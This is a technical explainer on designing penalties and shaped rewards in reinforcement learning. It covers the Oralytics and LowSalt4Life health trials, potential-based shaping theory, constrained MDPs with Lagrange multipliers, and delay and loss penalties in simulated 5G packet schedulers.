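The 2024 design document used weights of 100 and 100 only while the team settled the other parts of the algorithm. It then describes a new search over weights from 0 to 180, so the planned values should not be taken for those of the trial. In these later simulations, average brushing quality ranged from roughly 69 to 72 seconds depending on the weights, if messages had the larger of two assumed effects and tired users stopped responding completely. With the smaller effect, it ranged only from about 64.4 to 65.6 seconds.

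The simulations give good reason to include some penalty if people tire in the way the designers assumed. They are much weaker evidence that the penalty has the right form, because the simulated users tire at exactly the thresholds that trigger it. Good brushers tire when messages are sent at more than half of recent decisions, and everyone tires at more than 80%. A real user might tire at 30%, or might tire of repetitive messages regardless of how many arrive. The simulations can help to choose the penalty's weights, but they cannot show that 0.5 and 0.8 are the right thresholds.

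Even for these simulated users, the penalty does not always fall on the message that does the harm. For example, if $\bar A_t$ is 0.45 for a good brusher, another message incurs no penalty, but it can raise the average to 0.53 and make the user tire. Once the average is above 0.5, every further message incurs the full penalty, although the user's response may not shrink again until the next weekly check. The formula for $\eta(s)$ implies that the message that raised the average above 0.5 should have received much of the penalty.

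### What the trial showed

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven, leaving 72 for the analysis. The algorithm learned one model from everybody's data and updated it weekly.

To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, the researchers looked at its estimate of the benefit of sending a message in 16 states. For each state, they simulated the trial 500 times with users for whom messages made no difference in that state, and compared the real estimates with the simulated ones. The real estimates stood out in some states. The algorithm learned that a message helps in the evening if a person has been brushing poorly, has received few messages and did not open the app the day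 before. It learned that a message does not help in the morning if the person has been brushing for about 100 seconds, has received messages at 45% of recent decisions and opened the app the day before. In a third state, messages had seemed to help, but the estimate was no different from what chance would produce.

This is decent evidence that a bandit can learn from so little data, but it covers only immediate effects. Everyone in the trial had the same penalty, so there is no group with a different penalty, or none, to compare them with. The algorithm randomized whether to send each message, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Researchers could in principle use that randomness to estimate how a message changes the response to later ones, but the test of the 16 states does not measure this.

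The trial also produced little data from the situations in which the penalty applies. At three quarters of the decisions, the person had received messages at no more than about 45% of recent decisions, which is below both thresholds, so the penalty was zero. The penalty for good brushers also requires recent brushing quality above 111 seconds, but it was about 100 seconds or less three quarters of the time. The penalty may have helped keep the number of messages low, but this is uncertain because the designers had also set the algorithm to send a message only about 30% of the time when it estimated no benefit either way.

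The derivation treats the penalty as a known amount that the learner compares with the immediate gain in brushing. The algorithm instead subtracted the penalty from the reward and fitted a linear model to the result, using features such as $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$. A linear model in these features cannot reproduce a penalty that jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold. It smooths the jump, so it can underestimate the penalty above the threshold and apply some of it below, where the designers wanted none. Because the fitted reward includes the penalty, the estimates also mix the effect of a message on brushing with the designers' opinion about its later cost.

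Besides the penalty, the team protected participants with daily staff checks for anyone who had received too many messages or too few, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024). *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) describes a second trial, which was planned for late spring 2025 to compare ordinary dental care with ordinary care plus a revised version of the app. The trial's main outcome is dental health at the end, which is closer to what the designers care about than seconds of brushing. But the trial tests the whole package, so a good result would not show that the penalty for messages was the right size.

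### HeartSteps and LowSalt4Life 2

HeartSteps, a health app that encourages physical activity, used such a term before Oralytics did. Its algorithm, which Liao, Greenewald and colleagues published in 2019, is also a modified bandit with a term for the effect of the present action on later rewards. Trella and colleagues point out that this term depends only on past actions, not on how the user has been doing. Two people with the same history of messages would have the same delayed cost, even if one exercised regularly and the other not at all. The Oralytics penalty would also depend only on past actions if $\xi_1$ were zero.

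Which version is better depends on whether people who are doing well tire sooner. If they do, a term based on messages alone will penalize messages too little for them or too much for everyone else. If they do not, the extra condition in Oralytics adds an error that HeartSteps avoids. Trella and colleagues note that the HeartSteps work did not test its term on simulated users with delayed effects or give explicit advice on choosing its settings. They do both using their own simulations, with the limits already described.

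LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the phone may send a notification. For some participants, a bandit learns when to send one. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) explains that measuring what people chose to eat at that moment was impractical, because asking them each time would have been a burden and their answers might have been unreliable. So the reward is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes.

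This reward includes no penalty for tiring people. The model allows the effect of notifications to change after two months and again after four, so it can detect a decline in people's response. As in Oralytics, this helps only after the decline has happened. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that future work add a penalty like the one in Oralytics.

The team also warns of an error in the proxy itself. Someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and will then open it less often even though they are eating as the team hoped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that late in the study a notification raises the chance of a low-salt choice from 60% to 70%, but raises the chance of opening the app only from 4% to 5%. The benefit measured by the reward is then one percentage point instead of ten, and the algorithm may send fewer notifications than it should. The team accepted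 this risk because people might be tired of notifications by then.

That is a reasonable bet for one trial, but the sizes of the two effects are unrelated. The fall in app use depends on how well people have learned the habit, and the harm from notifications depends on how tired they are. A participant who has learned the habit and still finds reminders useful would get too few. If designers later add a penalty for tiredness and keep the same reward, both will reduce the number of notifications, so a penalty of the right size for the true objective would be too large for this proxy.

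### What the designer has to know

In the two-action example, the future loss is 1 whatever the learner does next. In most real problems, the loss depends on the learner's later actions. When a user tires of messages, for example, the loss is the good that later messages would have done, so nothing is lost if the app was not going to send any more.

Suppose that a message normally adds 10 seconds of brushing, and that one message too many halves this effect for a week, or 14 decisions. With no discounting, the loss is 5 seconds for each message the app sends during that week:

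| Share of decisions with a message in the following week | Future loss from the message too many |
|---|---|
| 80% | 56 seconds |
| 50% | 35 seconds |
| 20% | 14 seconds |

The right penalty depends on the policy the app will follow afterward, and the penalty itself changes that policy. If designers observe an app that sends messages at 80% of decisions, they may correctly estimate the loss at 56 seconds. Once they set the penalty to that amount, the app sends fewer messages, and 56 seconds is too high.

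The right penalty also depends on how much time is left. At the last of the 140 decisions in Oralytics, there are no later messages for the current one to make less effective, so the penalty should be zero if only brushing during the study counts. The formula doesn't include the day of the study, so the penalty is the same on day 70 as on day 20. If the app is meant to keep people brushing after the study, the penalty should remain, but its size then depends on what happens after the period the data cover.

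With a correct model of the users, designers could resolve the circularity by iterating. They would compute the future loss under the current policy, subtract it from the reward as a penalty, find the best policy under that penalty, and compute the loss again. Each round gives a policy at least as good as the one before, and in a problem with finitely many states and actions the process ends at the best one. This is policy iteration, a standard method for solving the Bellman equation. It requires knowing the future loss in every state, which the Oralytics designers did not know when they chose a bandit with a hand-made penalty.

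Data from the running app may not supply it either. A penalty on heavy messaging makes the algorithm avoid it, so the data contain few people who received many messages. If the penalty is too large, the algorithm has stopped messaging the people whose data could show this.

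## Which penalties leave the best policy unchanged

The penalty in Oralytics had to be about the right size, but *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that one family of added rewards never changes which policies are best, whatever the size of those rewards.

Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner toward its goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which this went wrong. A learner had to ride a bicycle to a goal and received a bonus for making progress. It learned to ride in circles, which earned the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

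### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential $\Phi$ and, apart from the effect of discounting, subtracts the same amount for moving back. For any bounded $\Phi$, this extra reward provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

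To prove this, add up the discounted extra rewards over the first $T$ steps of a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Arriving in $s_1$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ to the return, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. The terms cancel in this way for every state between the first and the last, so a cyclist who rides in circles loses on one half of the circle the extra reward gained on the other. If the run goes on forever, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The learner does not choose its starting state, so the extra rewards change the return of every policy by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

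(According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse for a designer who adds a reward that depends on the present state, the action and the next state, without knowing the transition probabilities or the original rewards. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any addition that lacks the potential form changes the best policy in some problem.

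The converse still allows a reward without the potential form to be harmless in some problems. In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.4. A bonus of 0.3 for each defection does not have the potential form, but cooperating is still better by 0.1. A bonus of 0.6 makes defecting better by 0.2. To know which bonuses are harmless, the designer has to know the original difference of 0.4. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of harmless reward changes for a given task.

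### Why the last state needs potential zero

If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the sum. Policies that end in different states or at different times then receive different totals. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

Suppose a transmitter has one packet. It can discard the packet immediately for no reward, or wait and deliver it in the third slot for a reward of 1. The episode ends when the packet is discarded or delivered. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering is worth 0.81, so it is the better policy. The designers then subtract 1 from the reward in every slot until the episode ends. This penalty has the potential form, because a potential of 10 in every state gives $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$.

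| | No charge | Charge of 1 per slot | Same charge, terminal potential zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard at once | 0 | −1.00 | −10.00 |
| Deliver in the third slot | 0.81 | −1.90 | −9.19 |

The charge makes discarding the better policy, because discarding avoids two slots of charges. If the terminal potential is zero, the charge for the last step is 10 instead of 1. Both policies then incur 10 in total charges, and delivering is again better by 0.81.

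Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that subtracting the same constant from every reward can change the best policy when episodes end. The same subtraction would not change the best policy in a task that never ends. They add that the shaping potential must be zero at the end of an episode even when training cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. A neural network that learns the potential may not output zero there, so the designer has to set it to zero.

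### Hidden states, beliefs and histories

The proof sums the potentials over the states that occurred and does not depend on the policy's observations. If training applies every term, the total is still $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy among those that use only the available observations does not change. If some terms go unrecorded, the remaining terms no longer cancel.

Designers can also define the potential on beliefs. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, studied a model insect that flies upwind in search of the source of a smell. Turbulence breaks the smell into patches, so the insect detects it only now and then and has to keep a belief about where the source is. Adding the same number to the value of every action available at a belief $b$ does not change which action is best. By substituting such shifted values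 into the Bellman equation, Heinonen and colleagues showed that the equation still holds with an extra reward, which in the standard sign convention is

$$F(b,a) = \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,\Phi(b_{o,a}) - \Phi(b)$$

Here $b_{o,a}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$.

They chose a potential that rises as the expected distance to the source falls. On a grid of 81 by 41 points, the resulting policy found the source faster on average than every rule of thumb they tested, and they could not match that result without shaping. On grids of about a hundred points, shaping was unnecessary and even harmful. They also warn that a bonus for detecting the smell would make the policy slower to reach the source.

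The packet transmitter's designers might similarly want to encourage it to test the channel. They could set the potential to ten times the distance between the transmitter's belief $b$ and one half, so that certainty scores highly. After a failed attempt, $b$ is 0.2 and the potential is 3. If the transmitter sends, its belief becomes 0.9 with probability 0.2 and stays at 0.2 otherwise, for an average potential of 3.2. If it stays silent, its belief becomes 0.34 and the potential 1.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, sending therefore earns 1.44 more in extra reward. In the next slot, the potential of the new belief is subtracted from the reward. That potential is on average 1.6 higher if the transmitter sent, or 1.44 after discounting, which cancels the earlier gain. The extra reward may speed up learning, but it cannot make testing the channel worthwhile if it was not worthwhile already.

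A potential can also depend on the whole history of actions and observations. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues about learners that train on many tasks to become better at learning. For these learners, a penalty leaves the best learning method unchanged if and only if it has the potential form, with the potential defined on histories.

### Potentials that change and bonuses that depend on the action

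Designers may want to revise the potential during training, for example to use the learner's latest value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward for step $k$ is $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$, where the subscripts number the versions of the potential. The extra reward for the next step subtracts the same $\Phi_{k+1}(s')$, so the terms still cancel.

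Bahrpeyma shows that a modern system can easily break this pairing. Many systems store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Suppose a state had potential 5 when the learner reached it, and a revision later raises this to 8. If the system updates the reward for arriving but not the one for leaving, the learner gains $\gamma \times 8$ and loses only $\gamma \times 5$. Recomputing both terms with the newest potential restores the form, but the rewards then shift with every revision, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns from shifting rewards. Bahrpeyma also warns that when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies only to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original problem.

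Other recent work drops the potential form. When ordinary rewards are rare, designers often give learners a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, called intrinsic motivation, but this bonus can distract the learner from the task. To prevent this, earlier methods took all the bonuses back at the end of the episode, took each one back after a delay, or shrank them to zero during training. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a learner rarely scores without a bonus. None of them did better than the uncorrected bonus.

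The paper's own method, ADOPS, estimates each action's value separately for the task's rewards and for the bonuses. If an action is worse than the best one on the task's rewards, ADOPS cuts its bonus just enough to keep it worse. If the action is among the best, ADOPS raises its bonus when necessary to keep it there. In the two-action example, it would leave a bonus of 0.3 for defecting unchanged and cut a bonus of 0.6 to just under 0.4. Unlike the earlier methods, it did better than the uncorrected bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

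Forbes and colleagues prove that some rewards that preserve the best policy cannot be written in the potential-based form used in earlier work. This does not contradict the converse proved by Ng and colleagues, because Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, uses estimates of each action's value in the problem at hand. Whether ADOPS preserves the best policy therefore depends on those estimates. The exact version uses the true optimal values, which a learner does not have during training.

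### Penalties that add a missing cost

All these guarantees assume that the original reward is the correct objective. They apply to penalties that add no new cost for a far-sighted learner. A penalty meant to supply a missing cost has to change the best policy to serve its purpose.

If the packet transmitter's reward counted only energy, the best policy would be never to send, and any potential-based penalty would leave that policy the best. Dutta and colleagues' penalty on queue length works because it does not have the potential form. A penalty on the change in queue length comes much closer to that form. ADOPS would not help either, because it would treat never sending as the correct policy and adjust the penalty until it no longer made the transmitter send.

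In the single-packet example, if waiting does the user no harm, the penalty of 1 per slot leads the transmitter to discard a packet it should deliver. But if each slot of waiting does 1 unit of harm, discarding is the right policy, and setting the terminal potential to zero removes the effect that the designers wanted.

Designers can tell which kind of penalty they have by comparing its expected discounted total under different policies that start from the same state. If the total is the same for every policy, the penalty only guides learning. If it differs, the penalty favors some policies over others, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it does so by the right amount. The designers then need evidence about the true cost, such as how much a user loses when a packet is late.

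### A potential equal to the future value

The theorem assumes that the learner uses the same discount factor as the shaping reward. A myopic learner does not, so potential-based shaping can change what it does, and one potential makes it choose as a far-sighted learner would. If $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$, the expected reward for action $a$ becomes

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] - V^*(s)$$

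The first two terms are the bracketed expression in the Bellman equation, and $V^*(s)$ is the maximum of that expression over actions. The best actions therefore score zero and all others score less, so a learner that considers only immediate reward will pick a best action.

In the two-action example with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal value is 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection. The shaped rewards are:

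| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 − 0.9 + 1 = −0.4 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 − 0.9 − 0 = −0.4 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

With shaping, defecting looks worse by 0.4, as it did with the flat penalty of 0.9. A far-sighted learner would count the harm twice under the flat penalty, but not under shaping. After a defection, shaping subtracts 0.9 from the reward immediately and adds 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 at the time of the defection. These cancel for a far-sighted learner, but a myopic learner counts only the subtraction.

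In practice, designers have to approximate $V^*$, because it is what training is meant to find. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a system that learned directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. Its main test, balancing a pole on a cart, used a value function computed in simulation as the potential. When that function was too inaccurate, the learner needed a higher discount factor, so it had to learn more about later rewards from its own experience.

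Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used $V^*$ as the potential for a learner crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When the learner's initial estimate for every action was 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. An initial estimate of 1 makes every untried action look better than the best one, which scores 0. With −1, even a poor action can look good once the learner has tried it, so it may keep repeating that action. Learning was fast with an initial estimate of 0 and most reliable with 0.01.

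### Penalties that enforce a limit

Designers may not know what a slot of delay costs the user, but they may know the longest average delay the user will accept. They can then ask for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total or average of the cost, and $d$ is the limit. A decision process with such limits is a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the usual way of solving one, which is to turn the limit into a penalty with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

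$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of a single step. Training then adjusts the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

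Suppose a transmitter can follow one of two policies. The slow policy waits for good conditions, uses 4 units of energy per slot and has an average delay of 12 slots. The fast policy uses 10 units and has an average delay of 4 slots. The average delay may not exceed 6 slots. The last three columns give the energy plus the weighted delay.

| Policy | Energy | Average delay | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
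|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Fast in three runs out of four, otherwise slow | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 | 13 | 14.5 |

The slow policy breaks the limit, and the fast one uses more energy than the limit requires. Choosing between them at random at the start of each run, with a probability of 0.75 for the fast policy, meets the limit with the least energy. Kushwaha and colleagues first mention randomising as something that several limits may require, but in this example a single limit requires it.

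No weight makes this mixture the only best policy. The slow policy is best when the weight is below 0.75, the fast policy is best when it is above 0.75, and every mixture of the two is equally good at exactly 0.75. If the limit were 8 slots instead of 6, the right mixture would be half and half, but the multiplier would still be 0.75.

With a step size of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0, training first produces the slow policy three times, which raises the weight to 0.9. The fast policy then lowers it to 0.7, and the slow policy raises it to 1. Training then repeats a cycle of three rounds with the fast policy and one with the slow. The delay averages exactly 6 slots over the cycle. But designers who use only the last policy will get a delay of either 4 or 12 slots, so they have to keep the mixture.

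Kushwaha and colleagues report the conditions under which the method finds the constrained optimum. If a problem has finitely many states and actions, and mild further conditions hold, the smallest value over $\lambda$ of the best penalised return equals the best return within the limit. This result relies on policies that may randomise. It also applies to the average that the policy actually produces, including the effect of any states it cannot observe.

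Some operators may not accept random behaviour. Suppose there is also a medium policy that uses 9 units of energy and has an average delay of 6 slots. It uses the least energy of any single policy that meets the limit. Its penalised cost is 12 at a weight of 0.5, 13.5 at 0.75 and 15 at 1. At every weight, either the slow or the fast policy has a lower penalised cost, so no search over weights will find the medium policy.

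*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Control for Reliable Mission-Critical Wireless Transmission* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a transmitter that must deliver a set number of packets by a deadline with a required probability, using as little power as possible. As the weight on success rises, the best policy stays the same over a range of weights, then switches to another when the weight equals the new policy's extra power divided by its extra probability of success. No weight makes a policy best if it lies above the line between two successive best policies, as the medium policy does. Among the policies that can be best at some weight, the paper's algorithm picks the lowest-power one that meets the requirement, which would be the fast policy in the invented example.

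Adjusting the weight does not keep the system within its limit during training, because the weight may start too low. Guo and colleagues avoid this by having the transmitter send at full power while the receiver records how the channel behaves. The receiver then learns a policy from the recordings, and the transmitter switches to that policy once it is ready.

### Why a fixed weight usually answers a different question

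Designers often choose a fixed penalty weight by hand. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements, because a weight sets an exchange rate rather than a level. A weight of 0.75 makes one slot of delay count as much as 0.75 units of energy. The resulting delay could be 4 slots or 12, depending on the available policies, which designers usually do not know in advance.

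Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. With every fixed penalty weight they tried, the classifier either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy. Adjusted multipliers reached the target over a wide range of step sizes. In another test, the researchers needed seven full training runs to find a fixed penalty weight that removed about half of a neural network's connections. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, but the two-policy example has the same difficulty.

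They also object that a fixed weight makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Raising the limit on delay from 6 slots to 8 is a visible decision, but lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.7 can pass for routine tuning, even though it would triple the average delay in the two-policy example.

A fixed weight is the right choice when designers know how much delay matters relative to energy and have no particular limit in mind. If a slot of delay is as bad for the user as using 0.8 units of energy, the fast policy has a lower combined total of energy and weighted delay (13.2) than the slow one (13.6), and a limit of 6 slots would push the transmitter toward a mixture of the two with a higher total.

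## Delay penalties in a packet scheduler

How well a delay penalty works depends on how delay is measured. A scheduler, the program in a base station that decides whose packets to send in each time slot, often learns from a penalty on queue length rather than on delay itself. Queue length closely tracks average delay as long as every packet gets through, but when buffers overflow, a policy can shorten the queue by losing packets.

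### Why schedulers count packets instead of timing them

A scheduler that acts on each packet's delay must track the age of every waiting packet in its state. A buffer that holds up to ten packets has only 11 possible queue lengths, but if each packet can be anywhere from 1 to 20 milliseconds old, it has about 30 million possible combinations of ages. Two such buffers have about 900 trillion. Omer, Malandra and colleagues chose queue length for this reason in *Performance Evaluation of 5G Delay-Sensitive Single-Carrier Multi-User Downlink Scheduling*. They expect the number of states to be a problem even for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle large state spaces.

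The base station may also be unable to measure end-to-end delay, which is the delay that matters. *PandORA* (2024), which compares 23 learned controllers for mobile networks, notes that only the receiver can measure it. For urgent traffic, it therefore penalizes the number of bytes in the transmission buffer. In one set of experiments, the median number of bytes was zero under every controller, so the medians could not be used to tell which controller served urgent traffic best.

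Little's law connects the queue to the delay. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof. Suppose someone records the number of packets in a buffer over a period of length $T$ that starts and ends with the buffer empty. Let $N$ be the number of packets that entered and $A$ the area under the graph of the number waiting. A packet that waits for a millisecond adds one to the count during that millisecond, and it also adds a millisecond to the total waiting time. The area $A$ therefore measures both. The average queue is $L = A/T$, the average delay is $W = A/N$, and packets entered at the rate $\lambda = N/T$, so

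$$L = \frac{A}{T} = \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A}{N} = \lambda W \qquad\text{and}\qquad W = \frac{L}{\lambda}$$

If five packets enter within 10 milliseconds and wait a total of 20 milliseconds, the average queue is 2, the rate is 0.5 per millisecond and the average delay is 4 milliseconds. Little's law holds even if packets arrive irregularly, and it holds for any order in which they leave. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, apply it to a wine lover who has 160 bottles on average and buys 96 a year. She can divide 160 by 96 to find that she keeps a bottle for 1.67 years on average, without tracking individual bottles.

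### Lost packets have no delay

The rate $\lambda$ counts only packets that enter the buffer. Suppose one packet arrives per millisecond, the base station loses none, and the queue averages 4 packets, so the average delay is 4 milliseconds. Under a different policy, the base station loses a fifth of the packets and the average queue falls to 2. The 0.8 packets per millisecond that enter the buffer then wait an average of 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 milliseconds. The queue penalty halves and the measured delay falls by more than a third, even though the base station loses a fifth of the packets.

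Whether users are better off under the second policy depends on how much harm a lost packet does. If losing a packet does as much harm as delaying it by $c$ milliseconds, the average harm per arriving packet is 4 under the first policy and 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × $c$ under the second. The second is better only if $c$ is below 10. Penalizing only queue length amounts to setting $c$ to zero.

The problem is most obvious in routers that drop packets on purpose to keep their queues short. A learner that controls the drop probability and is penalized only for delay could drop every packet. *Machine Learning Approaches for Active Queue Management* (2024), a survey of such learners, lists several whose rewards combine delay or queue length with the drop rate.

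### Five cost functions, solved exactly

Omer and colleagues measured the effect of reward choice in a simulated 5G base station with one channel and two users. The base station sends to one user in each one-millisecond slot. Each user has a buffer for ten 200-bit packets, and the base station loses any packet that arrives when the buffer is full. The scheduler observes both users' queues and channel quality. A user can receive one to four packets per slot with the weaker set of channel states, and five to eight with the better set.

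They took five functions from earlier work on scheduling. In the table, $b$ is the number of packets waiting for a user at the start of the slot, $b'$ is the number waiting at the start of the next, and $d$ is the number sent. $O$ is the expected number lost to overflow, $\lambda$ is the user's arrival rate, and $\alpha$ is the weight on overflow. The scheduler sums the function over both users. It minimises the first four and maximises the last.

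| Function | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | $b + \alpha O$ | Packets waiting when the slot begins |
| Change in queue | $\mathbb{E}[b'] - b + \alpha O$ | Expected growth of the queue during the slot |
| Leftover queue | $b - d + \alpha O$ | Packets still waiting after the transmission |
| Estimated delay | $b/\lambda + \alpha O$ | Queue length divided by the arrival rate |
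| Throughput | $d - \alpha O$ | Packets sent |

The problem has only 1,936 states, so Omer and colleagues could compute the best policy for each function by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.98. Because there is no learner, poor learning cannot explain the results. They compared these policies with Max-Weight, a standard rule that sends to the user with the largest product of queue length and channel capacity. They averaged each result over 30 runs of 50,000 slots.

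With no weight on overflow, the four queue-based functions gave similar results. They produced the shortest delays but many more lost packets than the throughput reward did.

| Arrivals | Channels | Throughput reward compared with Max-Weight | Queue-based costs compared with the throughput reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 250 kbps each | Equal | Delay −6.2%, losses −9.1% | Delay −7.6 to −8.1%, losses +58 to +63% |
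| Unequal, 250 and 175 kbps | Equal | Delay −7.2%, losses −14.6% | Delay −4.8 to −7.5%, losses +85 to +150% |
| Equal, 250 kbps each | One user's better | Delay −19.2%, losses −77.6% | Delay −2.6 to −3.1%, losses +127 to +157% |
| Unequal | One user's better | Delay −17.7%, losses −76.4% | Delay −1.4 to −2.2%, losses +124 to +201% |

Multiplying the figures in the first row shows that the queue-based costs result in about 13–14% less delay than Max-Weight but 44–48% more losses. When one user has a much better channel, the queue-based costs barely reduce delay and still result in more than twice as many lost packets as the throughput reward.

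The scheduler cannot discard packets deliberately, but it can neglect a buffer that is already full. Suppose user A's buffer is full with ten packets and user B's holds two. The channel can carry two packets to either user, and then one new packet arrives for each. If the scheduler sends to A, no packets are lost and the queues become 9 and 3, a total of 12. If it sends to B, the base station loses A's new packet, so the queues become 10 and 1, a smaller total of 11.

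The throughput reward avoids this because every packet that enters a buffer eventually leaves it. Over a long run, the number of packets sent equals the number admitted, so a scheduler that maximises the number sent also minimises losses.

### The price each function puts on a lost packet

The functions for queue length, change in queue, leftover queue and throughput have the same best policies once their prices for a lost packet are equal. To see this for the change in queue, split it into two parts:

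$$b' - b = (\gamma b' - b) + (1-\gamma)\,b'$$

The part in brackets has the potential-based form, so it does not affect which policy is best. The rest is the next slot's queue times 1 − 0.98, or 1/50. If $\alpha$ is zero, this scaling makes no difference. But the overflow term is not scaled down, so even a moderate $\alpha$ makes it outweigh the queue term. Omer and colleagues say this is why the results for this function were so much more sensitive to $\alpha$.

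The throughput reward is related to the same function. The queue grows by the number of arrivals $u$ and shrinks by the packets sent, except that the $o$ packets lost never join it:

$$b' = b - d + u - o \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = u - (b' - b) - o$$

Because the scheduler does not influence arrivals, maximising packets sent is the same as minimising the change in queue length plus the number of packets lost. An overflow weight of 1 in a penalty on the change in queue length is equivalent to an overflow weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ = 49 in a penalty on queue length itself (49 rather than 50 because $b'$ is counted one slot later than $b$). The table gives the equivalent queue-length weight for each function, which is the number of slots one packet would have to wait to incur the same penalty as losing it.

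| Function | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 20$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Leftover queue | 1 | 21 | 99 |
| Change in queue | 0 | 980 | 4,900 |
| Throughput | 49 | 1,029 | 4,949 |

Omer and colleagues recommend the throughput reward partly because it needs no tuning, but the discount factor in effect sets the penalty for losing a packet. Their discount factor makes a lost packet as bad as 49 milliseconds of waiting. A discount factor of 0.9 would make it as bad as 9 milliseconds, and 0.99 as bad as 99. The throughput reward is a good choice for users who consider a lost packet about as bad as a 49-millisecond wait, but changing the discount factor to speed up training also changes how heavily losses count relative to delay.

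The results for overflow weights from 0 to 100 fit this account. With equal arrivals and equal channels, adding a weight to the throughput reward reduced losses by only 0.3–1.7% and raised delay by 4.4–5.6%. With unequal arrivals, losses fell by 1.7–4.4% and delay rose by 7.2–8.4%. At a penalty of 49, the scheduler was already avoiding most avoidable losses, so a penalty of 1,029 mainly made packets wait longer. With the other functions, except the change in queue, raising the weight reduced losses and increased delay more gradually, so designers who use them have to choose the weight.

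### Dividing by the arrival rate

The estimated-delay function is meant to correct a different error: the same queue length means different delays for users with different arrival rates. At 250 kbps a user receives 1.25 packets per millisecond, so a queue of five packets means a delay of 4 milliseconds. At 175 kbps it means 5.7 milliseconds. Little's law holds for each user separately, so dividing each user's queue length by their arrival rate should give the right delays.

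The law requires the rate of admitted packets, but the function uses the rate of arrivals. If the base station loses a fifth of the first user's packets, it admits one per millisecond, and a queue of five means a delay of 5 milliseconds instead of 4. The more packets a user loses, the more the function underestimates the delay of the packets that are admitted.

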